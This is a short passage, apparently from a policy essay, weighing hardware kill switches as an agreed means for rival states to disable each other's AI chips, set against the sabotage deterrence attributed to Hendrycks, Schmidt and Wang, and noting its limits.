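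The kill switches give each state, by agreement, the power to sabotage its rival that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect it to get by hacking or bombing, with less doubt about whether the sabotage would work. They also address the commitment problem directly, since a state that broke the deal would lose the hardware it had gained under it. But the switches wouldn't remove better algorithms, which a state could run on any chips it had hidden. A government that feared a surprise attack might also hesitate to give its rival the switch.
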